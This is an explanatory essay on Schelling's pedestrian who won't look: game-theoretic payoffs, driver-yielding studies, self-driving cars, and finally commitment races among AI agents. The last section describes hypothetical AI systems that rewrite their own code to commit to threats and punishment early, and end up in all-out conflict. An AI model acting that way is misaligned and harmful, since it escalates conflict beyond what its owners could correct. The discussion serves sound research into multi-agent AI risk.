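# Schelling's pedestrian who won't look: how incapacity can be a bargaining advantage

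## How not looking changes the driver's choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from being unable to see a threat, understand it or respond to it. One of his examples is a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking and so leaves the driver to prevent the accident.

A simple game shows how this works. A pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches. She can cross or wait, and the driver can yield or drive on. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the four outcomes, with hers listed first.

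| | Driver yields | Driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 3, 1 | −10, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The pedestrian does better to cross if she expects the driver to yield (3 rather than 2), and to wait if she expects him to drive on (1 rather than −10). The driver reasons the same way. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither side would gain by changing their own choice alone. Either she crosses and he yields, or she waits and he drives on. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way.

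### What it costs her to see the car

A commitment, in Schelling's sense, is a visible and irreversible surrender of some of one's own options, made to influence another's choice. Suppose the driver commits himself first by holding a speed from which he will not brake. A pedestrian who sees this gets −10 if she crosses and 1 if she waits, so she waits. Suppose instead the driver knows that she will cross whatever he does, because she has not seen him and will not. He still has room to stop, and he gets 1 if he brakes and −5 if he doesn't, so he brakes. She then gets 3, two points more than when she saw him.

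A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell implies that a rational person deciding alone, whose result depends only on her own choice and on nature, never gains by blurring what she observes. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with a market of two firms. When the firms have equal costs and choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. When the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm produces more, and the second has to cut back and earns less than it did when they chose at the same time.

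The pedestrian can't look and then credibly act as if she had seen nothing. If she sees that a car will not stop and walks on anyway, she gets −10 instead of the 1 she would get by giving way, so the driver knows she won't walk on. More generally, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that generically every game has some small change in information that hurts the player who gains it, unless the modeller restricts in advance which changes count.

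The second mover is hurt by her rival's knowledge that she can see his choice, rather than by seeing it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) take up this point, which comes from the game theorist Abraham Neyman, in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. In their two-firm example, each firm earns 6 if the follower cannot see the leader's output. If she can, the leader earns 7 and she earns 2. They then let chance decide whether she can see it, and only she learns the result. If the probability that she can see is at most 2/3, the leader behaves as he would towards a follower who cannot, and she earns 6 in either case. If the probability is at least 3/4, he behaves as if she could certainly see, and she earns 2 even if she cannot. Between 2/3 and 3/4, no equilibrium exists in which the leader sticks to one output.

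So the pedestrian loses her two points because the driver is confident that she will see him. If he is not confident of this, being able to see does not hurt her.

### Averted eyes and the step off the kerb

Walking out without looking does two jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

If the pedestrian is still on the kerb and simply isn't looking, the driver knows that his speed can't influence her, so he can't make her wait by visibly refusing to brake. But he has no particular reason to think she will cross, either. They are playing ordinary chicken, with both equilibria still possible, plus a third in which each side randomises, where she crosses with probability 1/7 and he drives on with probability 1/12. Her expected payoff in this third equilibrium is 23/12, or about 1.92, which is more than the certain 1 she gets if she watches a committed driver, but far less than 3.

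Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, analyse a bargaining game in which refusing to look also leaves the outcome open. Players A and B each demand part of a sum, say 100 units, and get nothing if the demands add up to more. A demands first. If B sees the demand, A can ask for 99 or even for everything, since B can do no better than take what is left. If B instead commits beforehand not to look, and A sees him do so, A can no longer count on B taking what is left. But every pair of demands adding up to 100 is then an equilibrium, including the one that leaves B with a single unit. To predict a single outcome, Poulsen and Roos have to assume that the players settle on 50 each because an equal split is the obvious one.

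If the pedestrian steps into the road while watching the car, the driver can keep going and count on her to jump back. She then gets a payoff of 1, the same as if she had waited. Stepping out commits her only if she cannot see that the car is still coming.

Once the pedestrian has stepped into the road without looking, the driver has the last clear chance, the final opportunity to avoid a collision, and he has to yield. Because she can't respond to a car she doesn't see, she won't step back, so her step settles a contest that either of them could have won.

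### Bargaining by letter

Schelling used a house sale to show the advantage of being impossible to persuade. His example is set in a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, and the buyer and seller would each accept any price between $16,000 and $20,000. Whoever says the words first can get the best price in that range. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept that price or keep the house.

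If a buyer and seller bargain by post, each letter binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer may commit to paying no more than $16,000 while a letter committing the seller to accept at least $19,000 is already on its way. Neither can then retreat, so there is no sale.

Suppose next that no letter can reach the buyer, and the seller knows it. If she signs first, he won't know and may sign his own letter, in which case there is no deal. If he signs first, his letter reaches her and she accepts $16,000, since otherwise she gets nothing. Her binding letter can never influence him and may well lose her the sale, so she had better not write one. Schelling concluded that the advantage may go to the party who cannot receive messages, provided the other side knows this, because a rival commitment cannot deter that party.

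The driver is in the same position as the seller. If the pedestrian cannot see him, he gains nothing by resolving to drive on regardless, because his resolve cannot influence her choice. If she waits, he earns 3 whether he has resolved to drive on or keeps a foot over the brake. If she crosses, he earns −5 if he has resolved to drive on and 1 if he is ready to brake.

Schelling noticed that failing to understand a message can work as well as failing to receive it. Someone who doesn't recognize the other party's signal of commitment cannot give way to it, and if the other party is aware of this, he knows that only his own restraint will prevent a stalemate. A visitor who doesn't know what flashing headlights mean in a town therefore has some of the same bargaining advantage as a pedestrian who can't see them.

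### Seen, and seen in time

Not looking changes the driver's choice only if the driver notices it. Poulsen and Roos include a version of their game in which A never learns whether B has chosen to look. B then gains nothing by refusing to look. Looking has no downside and can help B respond, so A assumes that B has looked and demands nearly everything. This prediction also requires that B not use a strategy that some other strategy always matches or beats. Similarly, a driver who can't tell whether the pedestrian has seen him will assume that she has and keep driving.

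The advantage of not looking may depend on how clearly the driver notices it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation of a first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. In an equilibrium without randomising, the second mover already knows what the first will do, so he treats any signal to the contrary as an error and responds as planned. The first mover therefore can't influence him by choosing a different move.

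Noise does less damage in Chicken than in the two-firm market. In the market, a leader whose output the follower ignores would rather produce a different amount, so the leader's favoured outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the street, a pedestrian who expects the driver to yield still wants to cross, so her favoured outcome remains an equilibrium. But noise also makes the driver's favoured outcome an equilibrium again, so the pedestrian may still get her way but is no longer guaranteed to.

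Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. When these are allowed, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy found another way for commitment to lose its value. In many standard games, if observing the leader reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe at all. They also found that commitment regains its value when the players are less than perfectly rational.

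Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer seem to have the best answer for a street. The results about fragility require a follower who is completely certain what the leader will do and so has no reason to check. If he has any doubt about her preferences or her good sense, a glance is worth the effort. Few drivers are so sure a stranger will wait that they would take a figure in their headlights for a trick of the light. In a laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted either.

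Timing is a harder limit. Schelling insisted that a person who means to escape a threat by disbelief, obstinacy or absence must show it before the other side commits. A threat here is one side's declaration that it will respond to the other's act in a way that would hurt both and that it would then prefer to avoid. Being out of town when the messenger arrives is no use if the threat already binds the person who made it. A driver who sees from far off that an oblivious pedestrian is drifting towards the kerb has every reason not to build up speed. But if he is already going too fast to stop when she turns her head away, she gets 1 if she happens to wait and −10 if she doesn't, and she can't see that she needs to wait.

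### When the driver may fail to stop

A driver can be willing to yield and still unable to. Let q be the probability that he sees her, tries to stop and fails. Crossing blind then pays her 3(1 − q) − 10q, which is 3 − 13q. Waiting for a driver who drives on pays 1. Crossing blind is better only when

3 − 13q > 1, that is, when q < 2/13,

or a little over 15 per cent. That sounds generous, and it is generous only because −10 is a mild figure for being run over. Put her death at −1000 and the condition becomes 3 − 1003q > 1, so q must be below 2/1003, about one failure in 500. If the driver would have yielded to a waiting pedestrian anyway, so that waiting pays 2, the limits halve to 1/13 and 1/1003.

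The 13 in the first formula is the sum of two losses. When the brakes fail, she loses the crossing, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 1 even if she could have jumped clear. Because she is not looking, she cannot jump clear, and her payoff falls further, from 1 to −10. Looking would therefore have been worth 11 points to her each time the driver failed to stop. Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, describe this trade-off in general terms. They add a stage to their games in which players publicly choose whether to observe a signal. Declining benefits a player only if the gain from others changing their behaviour in response outweighs the loss from being less able to fit her own action to the facts.

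### Pretending not to see

If the driver believes her, the pedestrian does better by feigning incapacity than by really not looking. She pretends she can't see but stays able to see and retreat. Her payoff is 3 when the driver yields. When he doesn't, she jumps back and the payoffs are (1, 3). If his brakes fail at rate q, her expected payoff is 3 − 2q, which is higher than her payoff from waiting whenever q is below 1.

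The driver knows this too. Let p be the probability he puts on her being truly unaware. If he yields he gets 1 in either case. If he drives on he gets −5 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, or 3 − 8p on average. He yields when

1 > 3 − 8p, that is, when p > 1/4.

The driver doesn't need to be sure that the pedestrian hasn't seen him. A one-in-four chance is enough to make him yield, and the threshold falls the worse a collision would be for him. If he too values a collision at −1000, he yields once p, the probability that she hasn't seen him, passes 2/1003. The same fraction was the highest rate of brake failure at which she would cross without looking. Higher stakes for her therefore discourage crossing blind, while higher stakes for him make him give way on less evidence. Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, reached a related result for contracts. An agent who can gather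 private information before signing gains a strategic advantage from the possibility of having stayed uninformed, at least when the unknown fact can take only two values.

Below the threshold, pedestrians who truly haven't seen the driver are the ones who suffer. At p = 1/5, the driver expects 1.4 from driving on, so he does. A pedestrian who is only pretending steps back to the kerb and gets 1, while one who truly hasn't seen him gets −10. Schelling thought genuine ignorance was better than feigned ignorance because it is more convincing, but added that if it fails to convince and the other side commits, both sides lose.

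Pretending can also push a street below the threshold. Suppose that fewer than one pedestrian in four is truly unaware, and that a pretender who has to scramble back ends with 0.5 points, half a point less than if she had waited. In one equilibrium, just enough people pretend to keep the driver's estimate at exactly one in four, and he yields one time in five, which makes pretending no better than waiting (3 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1). He drives on the other four times, and on average one of those four pedestrians truly hasn't seen him and is hit. Real drivers don't compute mixed strategies, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the arithmetic. More pretending makes drivers less likely to believe that a pedestrian hasn't seen them, which puts the pedestrians who really haven't in more danger.

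### When neither side looks

A driver can use the same tactic by staring at his dashboard. If neither side can see the other's warnings, neither can deter the other, and the advantage of being the only one not looking disappears. If the pedestrian has also committed to crossing and the driver to driving on, the payoffs are −10 for her and −5 for him.

Schelling saw that the danger of both sides committing at once is a reason to hold back. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) shows which side should do so. A proposer and a responder divide 12 euros, and if they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 and the responder nothing. With no commitments, theory predicts that the proposer keeps all 12. If only the responder can bind herself to a minimum, she demands 10 and gets it. If both can bind themselves at the same time, any two demands that add up to 12 can be an equilibrium,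 provided the proposer gets at least 2. But a proposer with even a small doubt about the responder's demand does better not to commit, because he can then adjust his offer to her demand. By the same reasoning, the driver should stay ready to brake, which benefits the pedestrian just as the proposer's flexibility benefits the responder.

When neither has that flexibility, something outside the payoffs is most likely to guide them. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a close relative of chicken in which two people each claim an asset or defer. Suppose the asset is worth 99 and each person loses 1 in a fight. If they have no shared idea of who owns it, in the symmetric equilibrium each claims 99 times in 100, and fighting wipes out the asset's whole value, so both expect zero. If they share an understanding that one of them is the owner, they play one of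 the other equilibria and the fighting stops. A collision is far worse than such a fight, so the randomising pedestrian and driver clash much less often, but they still do so once in 84 encounters (1/7 × 1/12), even with perfect brakes.

### A gain taken from the driver

One can object that the blind pedestrian gains only what the driver loses. The payoffs in the table add up to 4 in every outcome except a collision, so when hers rises from 1 to 3, his falls from 3 to 1. Chlaß and Miettinen report that bargaining theory gives a similar result when backing down is a deliberate choice with costs that everyone knows. Commitment then typically changes who gets what but not the total.

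Once brakes can fail, the total shrinks. The driver who tries to yield expects 1 − 6q, and the two together expect 4 − 19q. With a failure rate of 5 per cent she gets 2.35, he gets 0.70, and 0.95 has vanished. She still prefers this to waiting. At her own break-even point of 2/13 the pair have between them 14/13, where a patient pedestrian would have left them 4. Her threshold takes no account of his losses, so everywhere below it she has a private reason to do something that is jointly wasteful. (Adding his points to hers assumes that they measure the same thing, which one may doubt, but both sides bear extra risk however one weighs them.)

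The objection is weaker if neither side would otherwise know who will give way. If that uncertainty led to a collision in one of every 84 encounters, a pedestrian who visibly crossed without looking would make the street safer as long as drivers failed to stop less often than that.

A recognised right of way does better still. It selects the equilibrium in which she crosses and he yields, and it lets her keep looking, so she can jump back unhurt if his brakes fail. But because she is looking, she still has the weakness she began with. If a driver expects her to wait for a fast car despite the rule, he can keep coming, and she will wait.

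## Do drivers give way to people who do not look?

The driver in the game brakes because he believes the pedestrian won't stop. To test how real drivers behave, Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) trained pedestrians to start crossing the street in the ordinary way in front of oncoming cars, and measured how much each car's speed changed. They varied whether the crossing was marked, how far away the car was, how fast it was approaching, whether one person or a group crossed, and whether the pedestrian looked at the car. They ran every combination, so the effect of looking can be separated from the effects of the other four factors. They repeated the experiment at a second site, for 960 trials in all.

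Drivers slowed or stopped more for pedestrians who did not look. They also gave way more to groups, at marked crossings, and when they were driving slowly or were still far away. Women and older drivers slowed more than others.

In *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, by Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, some pedestrians watched the car and tried to catch the driver's eye. Others feigned incapacity by pretending to be busy with a wallet or a paper, then walking out looking straight across the road. Drivers yielded more often to the second group at both sites, but the difference was statistically significant at only one. This is decent but not strong support for Schelling.

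The results for speed and distance also fit Schelling's argument, since a driver has to notice the pedestrian in time to stop. But drivers stop more readily when stopping is easy, whatever they believe about the pedestrian.

### A stare from the kerb

The psychologists Nicolas Guéguen, Sébastien Meineri and Chloé Eyssartier found that looking at drivers makes them more likely to stop. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, two men and two women took turns waiting at four French street crossings. They stared at the driver's face for ten cars in a row, until each stopped or drove past, and looked just above the driver's head for the next ten. Among the 2,560 drivers, 67.7 per cent of those who were stared at stopped, compared with 55.1 per cent of the others.

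The pedestrians in the two experiments were doing different things, so the results need not conflict. Guéguen's stood on the pavement, where no driver had to stop to avoid hitting them. Those who avoided eye contact still faced the traffic, so drivers had little reason to think they hadn't seen the car. In effect, the experiment compared asking drivers to stop, by making eye contact, with not asking. Katz's pedestrians were already walking into the road. A driver who kept going had to count on them to jump back, which was risky if they had never looked up.

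Fear of a collision and social pressure probably both affect drivers. Social pressure works even where there is no danger. The Association for Psychological Science mentions experiments from the 1970s in which drivers stopped more than twice as often for hitchhikers who looked them in the eye. Guéguen's team suggested that a stare may come across as an order or make the encounter friendlier.

There is less evidence that drivers fear hitting someone who isn't looking, and most of it comes from Katz. His drivers may have slowed out of concern for a distracted stranger, without thinking about who would win. Their motive makes little difference to the pedestrian, because Schelling's argument holds as long as the driver would rather brake than hit her.

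Pedestrians can rarely see a driver's eyes. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), two groups of 180 people judged photographs of an approaching car. At 15 metres, participants answered about nine times in ten that they couldn't tell where the driver was looking. The share who believed that pedestrians could make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79 per cent before the test to 53 per cent after it. This gives the pedestrian an advantage, because she can show a driver that she isn't looking, but he can't show her the same thing by staring at his dashboard and can signal only with the car's speed.

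### White canes

A white cane gives drivers good reason to believe that a pedestrian can't see them, but it increased yielding only modestly in a study of roundabouts cited by Bourquin and colleagues. Drivers yielded 63 per cent of the time to a pedestrian with a cane and 52 per cent without.

*Conditions that Influence Drivers' Yielding Behavior in Turning Vehicles at Intersections* (Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, 2014) reports 393 trials at seven American junctions. In each, a man stood at the corner as the light turned green and a driver waited to turn right across his path. About 33 per cent of drivers yielded when he had no cane and about 44 per cent when he held one in plain view, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other signals worked much better. When he held up a palm or took one step into the road while swinging the cane, the median driver had not reached the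 middle of the crosswalk after ten seconds, when the trial ended. When he only stood there with the cane, the median driver reached that point in about six seconds.

The game predicts this, because a blind man on the kerb can't respond to a driver's threat but hasn't claimed the road either. In the later study of gaze, at a roundabout exit in Kalamazoo, Michigan, Bourquin and colleagues found that 10 per cent of drivers yielded to a man standing with a cane, and all drivers yielded when he took one step into the gutter. The researchers call this a "reversible step" because he can take it back, although the driver sees someone who won't react to the car.

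When the pedestrian also looked towards the car, yielding to the step fell from 100 to 80 per cent, and yielding to the raised hand rose from 65 to 80 per cent. We would expect this if looking weakens a commitment but strengthens a request. But with only 60 trials across the four conditions, the differences could easily be chance. The cane also makes this a poor test, since drivers have little reason to think that a blind man who turns his head has seen them.

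A cane may also help by making its owner easier to notice, but visibility can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, drivers yielded more often when a pedestrian walked into the street with a cane than when the pedestrian did so without one, used a bright flag, or wore an orange reflective vest.

Sympathy is harder to rule out, because drivers also yield more readily to a mother with a pram, who can see and can stop. The law may also affect the comparison, since American states give extra protection to people with white canes, and stepping into a crosswalk can strengthen a driver's duty. The ordinary rules for turning drivers were the same whether or not the man held a cane, because he stood at the corner with the signal in his favour either way. A better test would compare a man with a cane to a man on crutches who watches the traffic, with both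 stepping out.

### Choosing not to know

Observers on a street can rarely tell whether someone chose not to look or failed to, but researchers can record that choice in a laboratory. Poulsen and Roos tested their bargaining game on 254 people in Copenhagen and published the results as *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010). In the game, player A demands a share of 100 points, and player B can refuse to see the demand. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner.

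In the version where A learned of B's choice, fewer than 40 per cent of B players at first refused to look. By the end more than 85 per cent did, and the average over all rounds was 70.7 per cent. B players who refused earned an average of 46.3 points a round, compared with 31.2 for those who looked. When A couldn't learn of the choice, only 18.2 per cent refused, and they earned 21.4 points against 33.7 for those who looked. People learned to use the tactic where it worked, but they needed practice, and a pedestrian gets less practice and her mistakes are more serious.

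B players who looked at A's demand lost much less by looking than theory predicts. In theory they would have ended up with one point or nothing, but A players demanded only 63 points from them on average. B players often punished greedier demands. In a version where B always saw the demand, 70 per cent of those facing a demand for 80 points asked for more than the remaining 20, so neither side got anything.

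The B players' gain also did not reduce the A players' earnings, which were 46.1 points when B refused to look and 45.9 when B looked. B's extra points came from deals that would otherwise have collapsed, whereas the pedestrian in the game gains at the driver's expense.

In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let players choose not to learn which of two games they were playing, and told their partners what they chose. Players understood that turning down free information could lead a partner to cooperate.

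Ignorance can also help by providing an excuse. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, ran an experiment with 592 people in which a proposer chose between two ways of dividing money, and a responder could accept or leave both with nothing. The proposer's preferred option always paid her €6, but in half the cases it left the responder with only €1. When the proposer knew this, 69 per cent of responders accepted, compared with 94 per cent when the experimenters had kept her ignorant.

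Ignorance seemed to help less when responders knew it was deliberate. They accepted 58 per cent of bad splits from proposers who had chosen not to know and 40 per cent from those who had chosen to find out, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, an attempt to find out could fail, so responders couldn't tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate. They then accepted 68 per cent of offers from ignorant proposers. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a pedestrian who makes a show of turning her back may annoy a driver who wouldn't be annoyed by one who was only distracted.

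Not knowing can also weaken a bargainer whose power comes from refusing bad offers. In *Deliberately ignoring unfairness*, a study of 1,370 people, 53 per cent of those receiving an offer chose not to find out whether it was fair. They rejected 6 per cent of unfair offers, compared with 39 per cent among those who found out. Ignorance may not have caused the difference. The two groups together rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were always told whether the offer was fair, so those who chose not to find out may already have been more willing to accept.

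### A driver who always brakes

Feigning incapacity only makes sense if the driver might otherwise keep going. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) considers the case where the driver is sure to stop. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity as long as it has room to brake. He expects such cars to be slow in dense cities, and planners to respond either with fences and jaywalking fines or by giving more streets over to pedestrians.

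A driver with more to lose from a collision yields on weaker evidence that the pedestrian hasn't seen him. A car designed never to risk hitting anyone yields if there is any chance that she won't step back. She doesn't need to pretend she hasn't seen it, because a threat to drive on would not be credible. She can keep walking while she watches the car, and still jump clear if its brakes fail.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, reach the same result for a cyclist at a crossing. The autonomous car always stops, so the cyclist always rides on. When they fine the cyclist 15 points for crossing in front of a stopped car, they find that the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone would not produce this, because it cuts the payoff for riding across from 20 to 5, which still beats the original payoff of 3 for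 waiting while the car also waits. The result reverses because they also raise the 3 to 15.

Another remedy is to make the car slightly less certain to brake. Roboticists call it the "freezing robot problem" when a machine stops for every obstacle and gets nowhere once people learn to push in front of it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, programmed a small car to randomly slow down or keep its speed, using probabilities from a repeated game of chicken, so that there was always some chance it would not yield. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps to match.

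When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show who had the advantage, because the experimenters moved the car's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. People were more likely to have given way as the distance shrank, as the model predicts, but they behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing three seconds.

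The pedestrians had little to fear from such a slow car, especially with a passenger on board who could cut the power. The passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without him. They could see the car and kept going because they trusted the brake. Soni and Fox did not compare their car with one that always yields, so it is unclear how much time the threat saves.

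Robotaxis now provide evidence from ordinary streets. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) covers a study of Waymo's driverless cars in four American cities. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for the reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is 92 per cent. These rates are per mile, so they don't show how often a car fails to stop when someone steps out.

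A fallen toddler is a very clear case of real incapacity. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that a Waymo in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a crosswalk. Her father says the car nearly ran her over, while the company says it would not have hit her.

*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, predicts that pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers will learn to exploit cars that always yield, until city traffic comes to a standstill. But a car can avoid collisions well without always giving way. Bindley (2025), in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes cars that used to wait for everyone but had become less likely to wait for pedestrians.

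Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him in one week. He would step onto a marked crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see if it stopped. According to Slashdot's *should waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks*, Waymo explained that its cars consider whether people seem about to cross or are just milling around.

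A car that makes this judgement can safely pass someone who watches it and hesitates. Walking out without looking might therefore work again, though it would be dangerous on Fowler's road, where the limit was 35 miles an hour. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road at a marked crosswalk. If they did, Fowler could cross while watching the car.

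## Commitment races and resistance to threats among AI agents

A self-driving car that always brakes gives way to anyone who knows how it works. An AI system that bargains for its owner would have the same weakness if it always chose the best response to what its opponent had already done. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that such systems might try to escape this weakness by committing themselves too early. He discusses the game of chicken, not Schelling's pedestrian, but the logic is the same.

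Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Faced with a credible threat, such an agent gives in if it expects refusing to be worse. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies. Concern for reputation restrains them, as when a child refuses to hand over his lunch money because giving in once would invite more demands, but he thinks the stakes can be high enough to outweigh that concern.

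When two such agents meet, the one that commits first wins, because the other learns of the commitment and adapts to it. Each therefore does better to commit before it finds out what the other has done, just as the pedestrian does better to step out before she looks. This rush to commit first is called a commitment race. Since both agents have the same reason to hurry, they may make incompatible commitments without knowing it and end up in conflict.

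In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems are only trying to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory for a while, then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One might define bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other might define it by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

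The two standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, about 67 to 33, because A could have used all 100 units and B only half of them. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share.

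Kokotajlo argues that even a capable system may not foresee this danger, because the pressure to commit acts early, when the system may not yet be wise enough. He takes little comfort from the rarity of costly fights among people, because people can't bind themselves at will, whereas a program can alter its own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, because such commitments help people and organisations to cooperate. Still, Kokotajlo doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

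### Looking by thinking

A pedestrian can avoid seeing a car by turning her head. Not looking is harder for an agent that can predict what another will do. In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" and "later" refer to what each agent has learned when it chooses, and clock time is only a metaphor for this. A system that predicts today that its rival will commit tomorrow has in effect already seen the commitment. If it is a coward, it gives in before the rival has done anything. Even a rough idea of the rival's incentives may have the same effect. To avoid looking, the system has to stop thinking about the rival, and perhaps about bargaining in general, and commit based on what it knows so far.

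A simple AI agent can get a better deal than a more intelligent one. Suppose the simple agent commits to fighting unless it gets 90 per cent of some resource, without considering how others will respond. A more intelligent agent that predicts this can only accept 10 per cent or fight.

Pretending not to look is also harder for an AI agent than for a pedestrian, who can peek out of the corner of her eye. If a rival can read the agent's reasoning, the agent can't think about that rival in secret. Kokotajlo concludes that bluffing is impossible in such cases, which adds to the pressure to commit before thinking further.

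A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), denies that this pressure exists. It treats the moment when an agent reads and verifies the others' commitments as a deadline, and says nothing forces the agent to commit hastily before then. That would work if an agent could study bargaining theory without yet predicting what its rivals will do, for instance by resolving not to think in detail about hostile agents until it had settled how it wants to bargain. But the two subjects overlap, because anyone who works out the incentives in chicken has already learned something about what the other driver is likely to do.

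### Making greed unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks only foolish agents would get caught in a commitment race. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one commits to demanding $6, so both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less on average than the $5 a fair demand would earn (6 × 5/6 = 5). Committing earlier wouldn't help, because his chance of accepting doesn't depend on who moved first.

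His rule also makes disagreements about fairness less destructive. If A demands 67 of the 100 units and B thinks 50 would be fair, B accepts about three times in four. A then averages 50 and B averages 25. Together they lose a quarter of the value, whereas Kokotajlo's two systems would have gone to war. People seem to punish greed more harshly than the rule requires. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, players who demanded 80 points averaged only 24 because their opponents refused so often. Refusing 38 per cent of the time would have been enough to make demanding 80 worse than asking for 50.

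Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably manage something like this, but he was less sure that developers would build such agents. Standard theories of rational choice recommend the best response to what others have done, so a system built on them, or one that adopted them early, might already be in the race before it could improve itself. He was optimistic overall, partly because most agents start out with some evolved or learned defences against exploitation, and bullies gain less when more of their targets have them. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general method of making decisions.

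Yudkowsky's answer also doesn't cover a player who commits to demanding $6 before learning that the other player will follow Yudkowsky's rule. Demanding $6 from someone you know will follow the rule is foolish, but this player expected to meet a coward. His commitment may have been a sensible bet at the time, and it still leads to refusals that cost both players money.

Developers seem to be building both kinds of agent. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. Some were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player scores more by betraying the other, but both score more if neither betrays than if both do. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so an agent that pursues only its own score will betray then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than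 half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. These figures are rough because Affonso ran the newest models only once in each condition.

### Deciding before the news arrives

Updatelessness means following the policy that looked best before some information arrived, even after it arrives. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he can tell that you would pay after heads. After heads, you gain nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

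Learning of a threat changes what an updateless agent does only if the agent had decided in advance that it should. The agent therefore gets the same advantage as the pedestrian who won't look, even though it sees the threat. Some people therefore hope that advanced AI systems will simply be updateless and so avoid trouble with one another.

But an updateless agent has to choose its policy using the beliefs it starts with. Suppose the pedestrian and driver can each commit or wait to see what the other does. A committed driver is as dangerous to the pedestrian as one whose brakes fail, so she commits if she thinks the chance of meeting a committed driver is below 2/13. The driver commits if he thinks the chance of meeting a committed pedestrian is below 1/4.

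If both agents start out with beliefs like these, both commit and they collide. Neither changes course when it sees the other, because each had already decided to ignore such information. Updatelessness only moves the race to an earlier moment, when each agent fixes the beliefs it will act on. An agent that has learned less by then is harder for its rivals to influence, but it is also more likely to be wrong about them.

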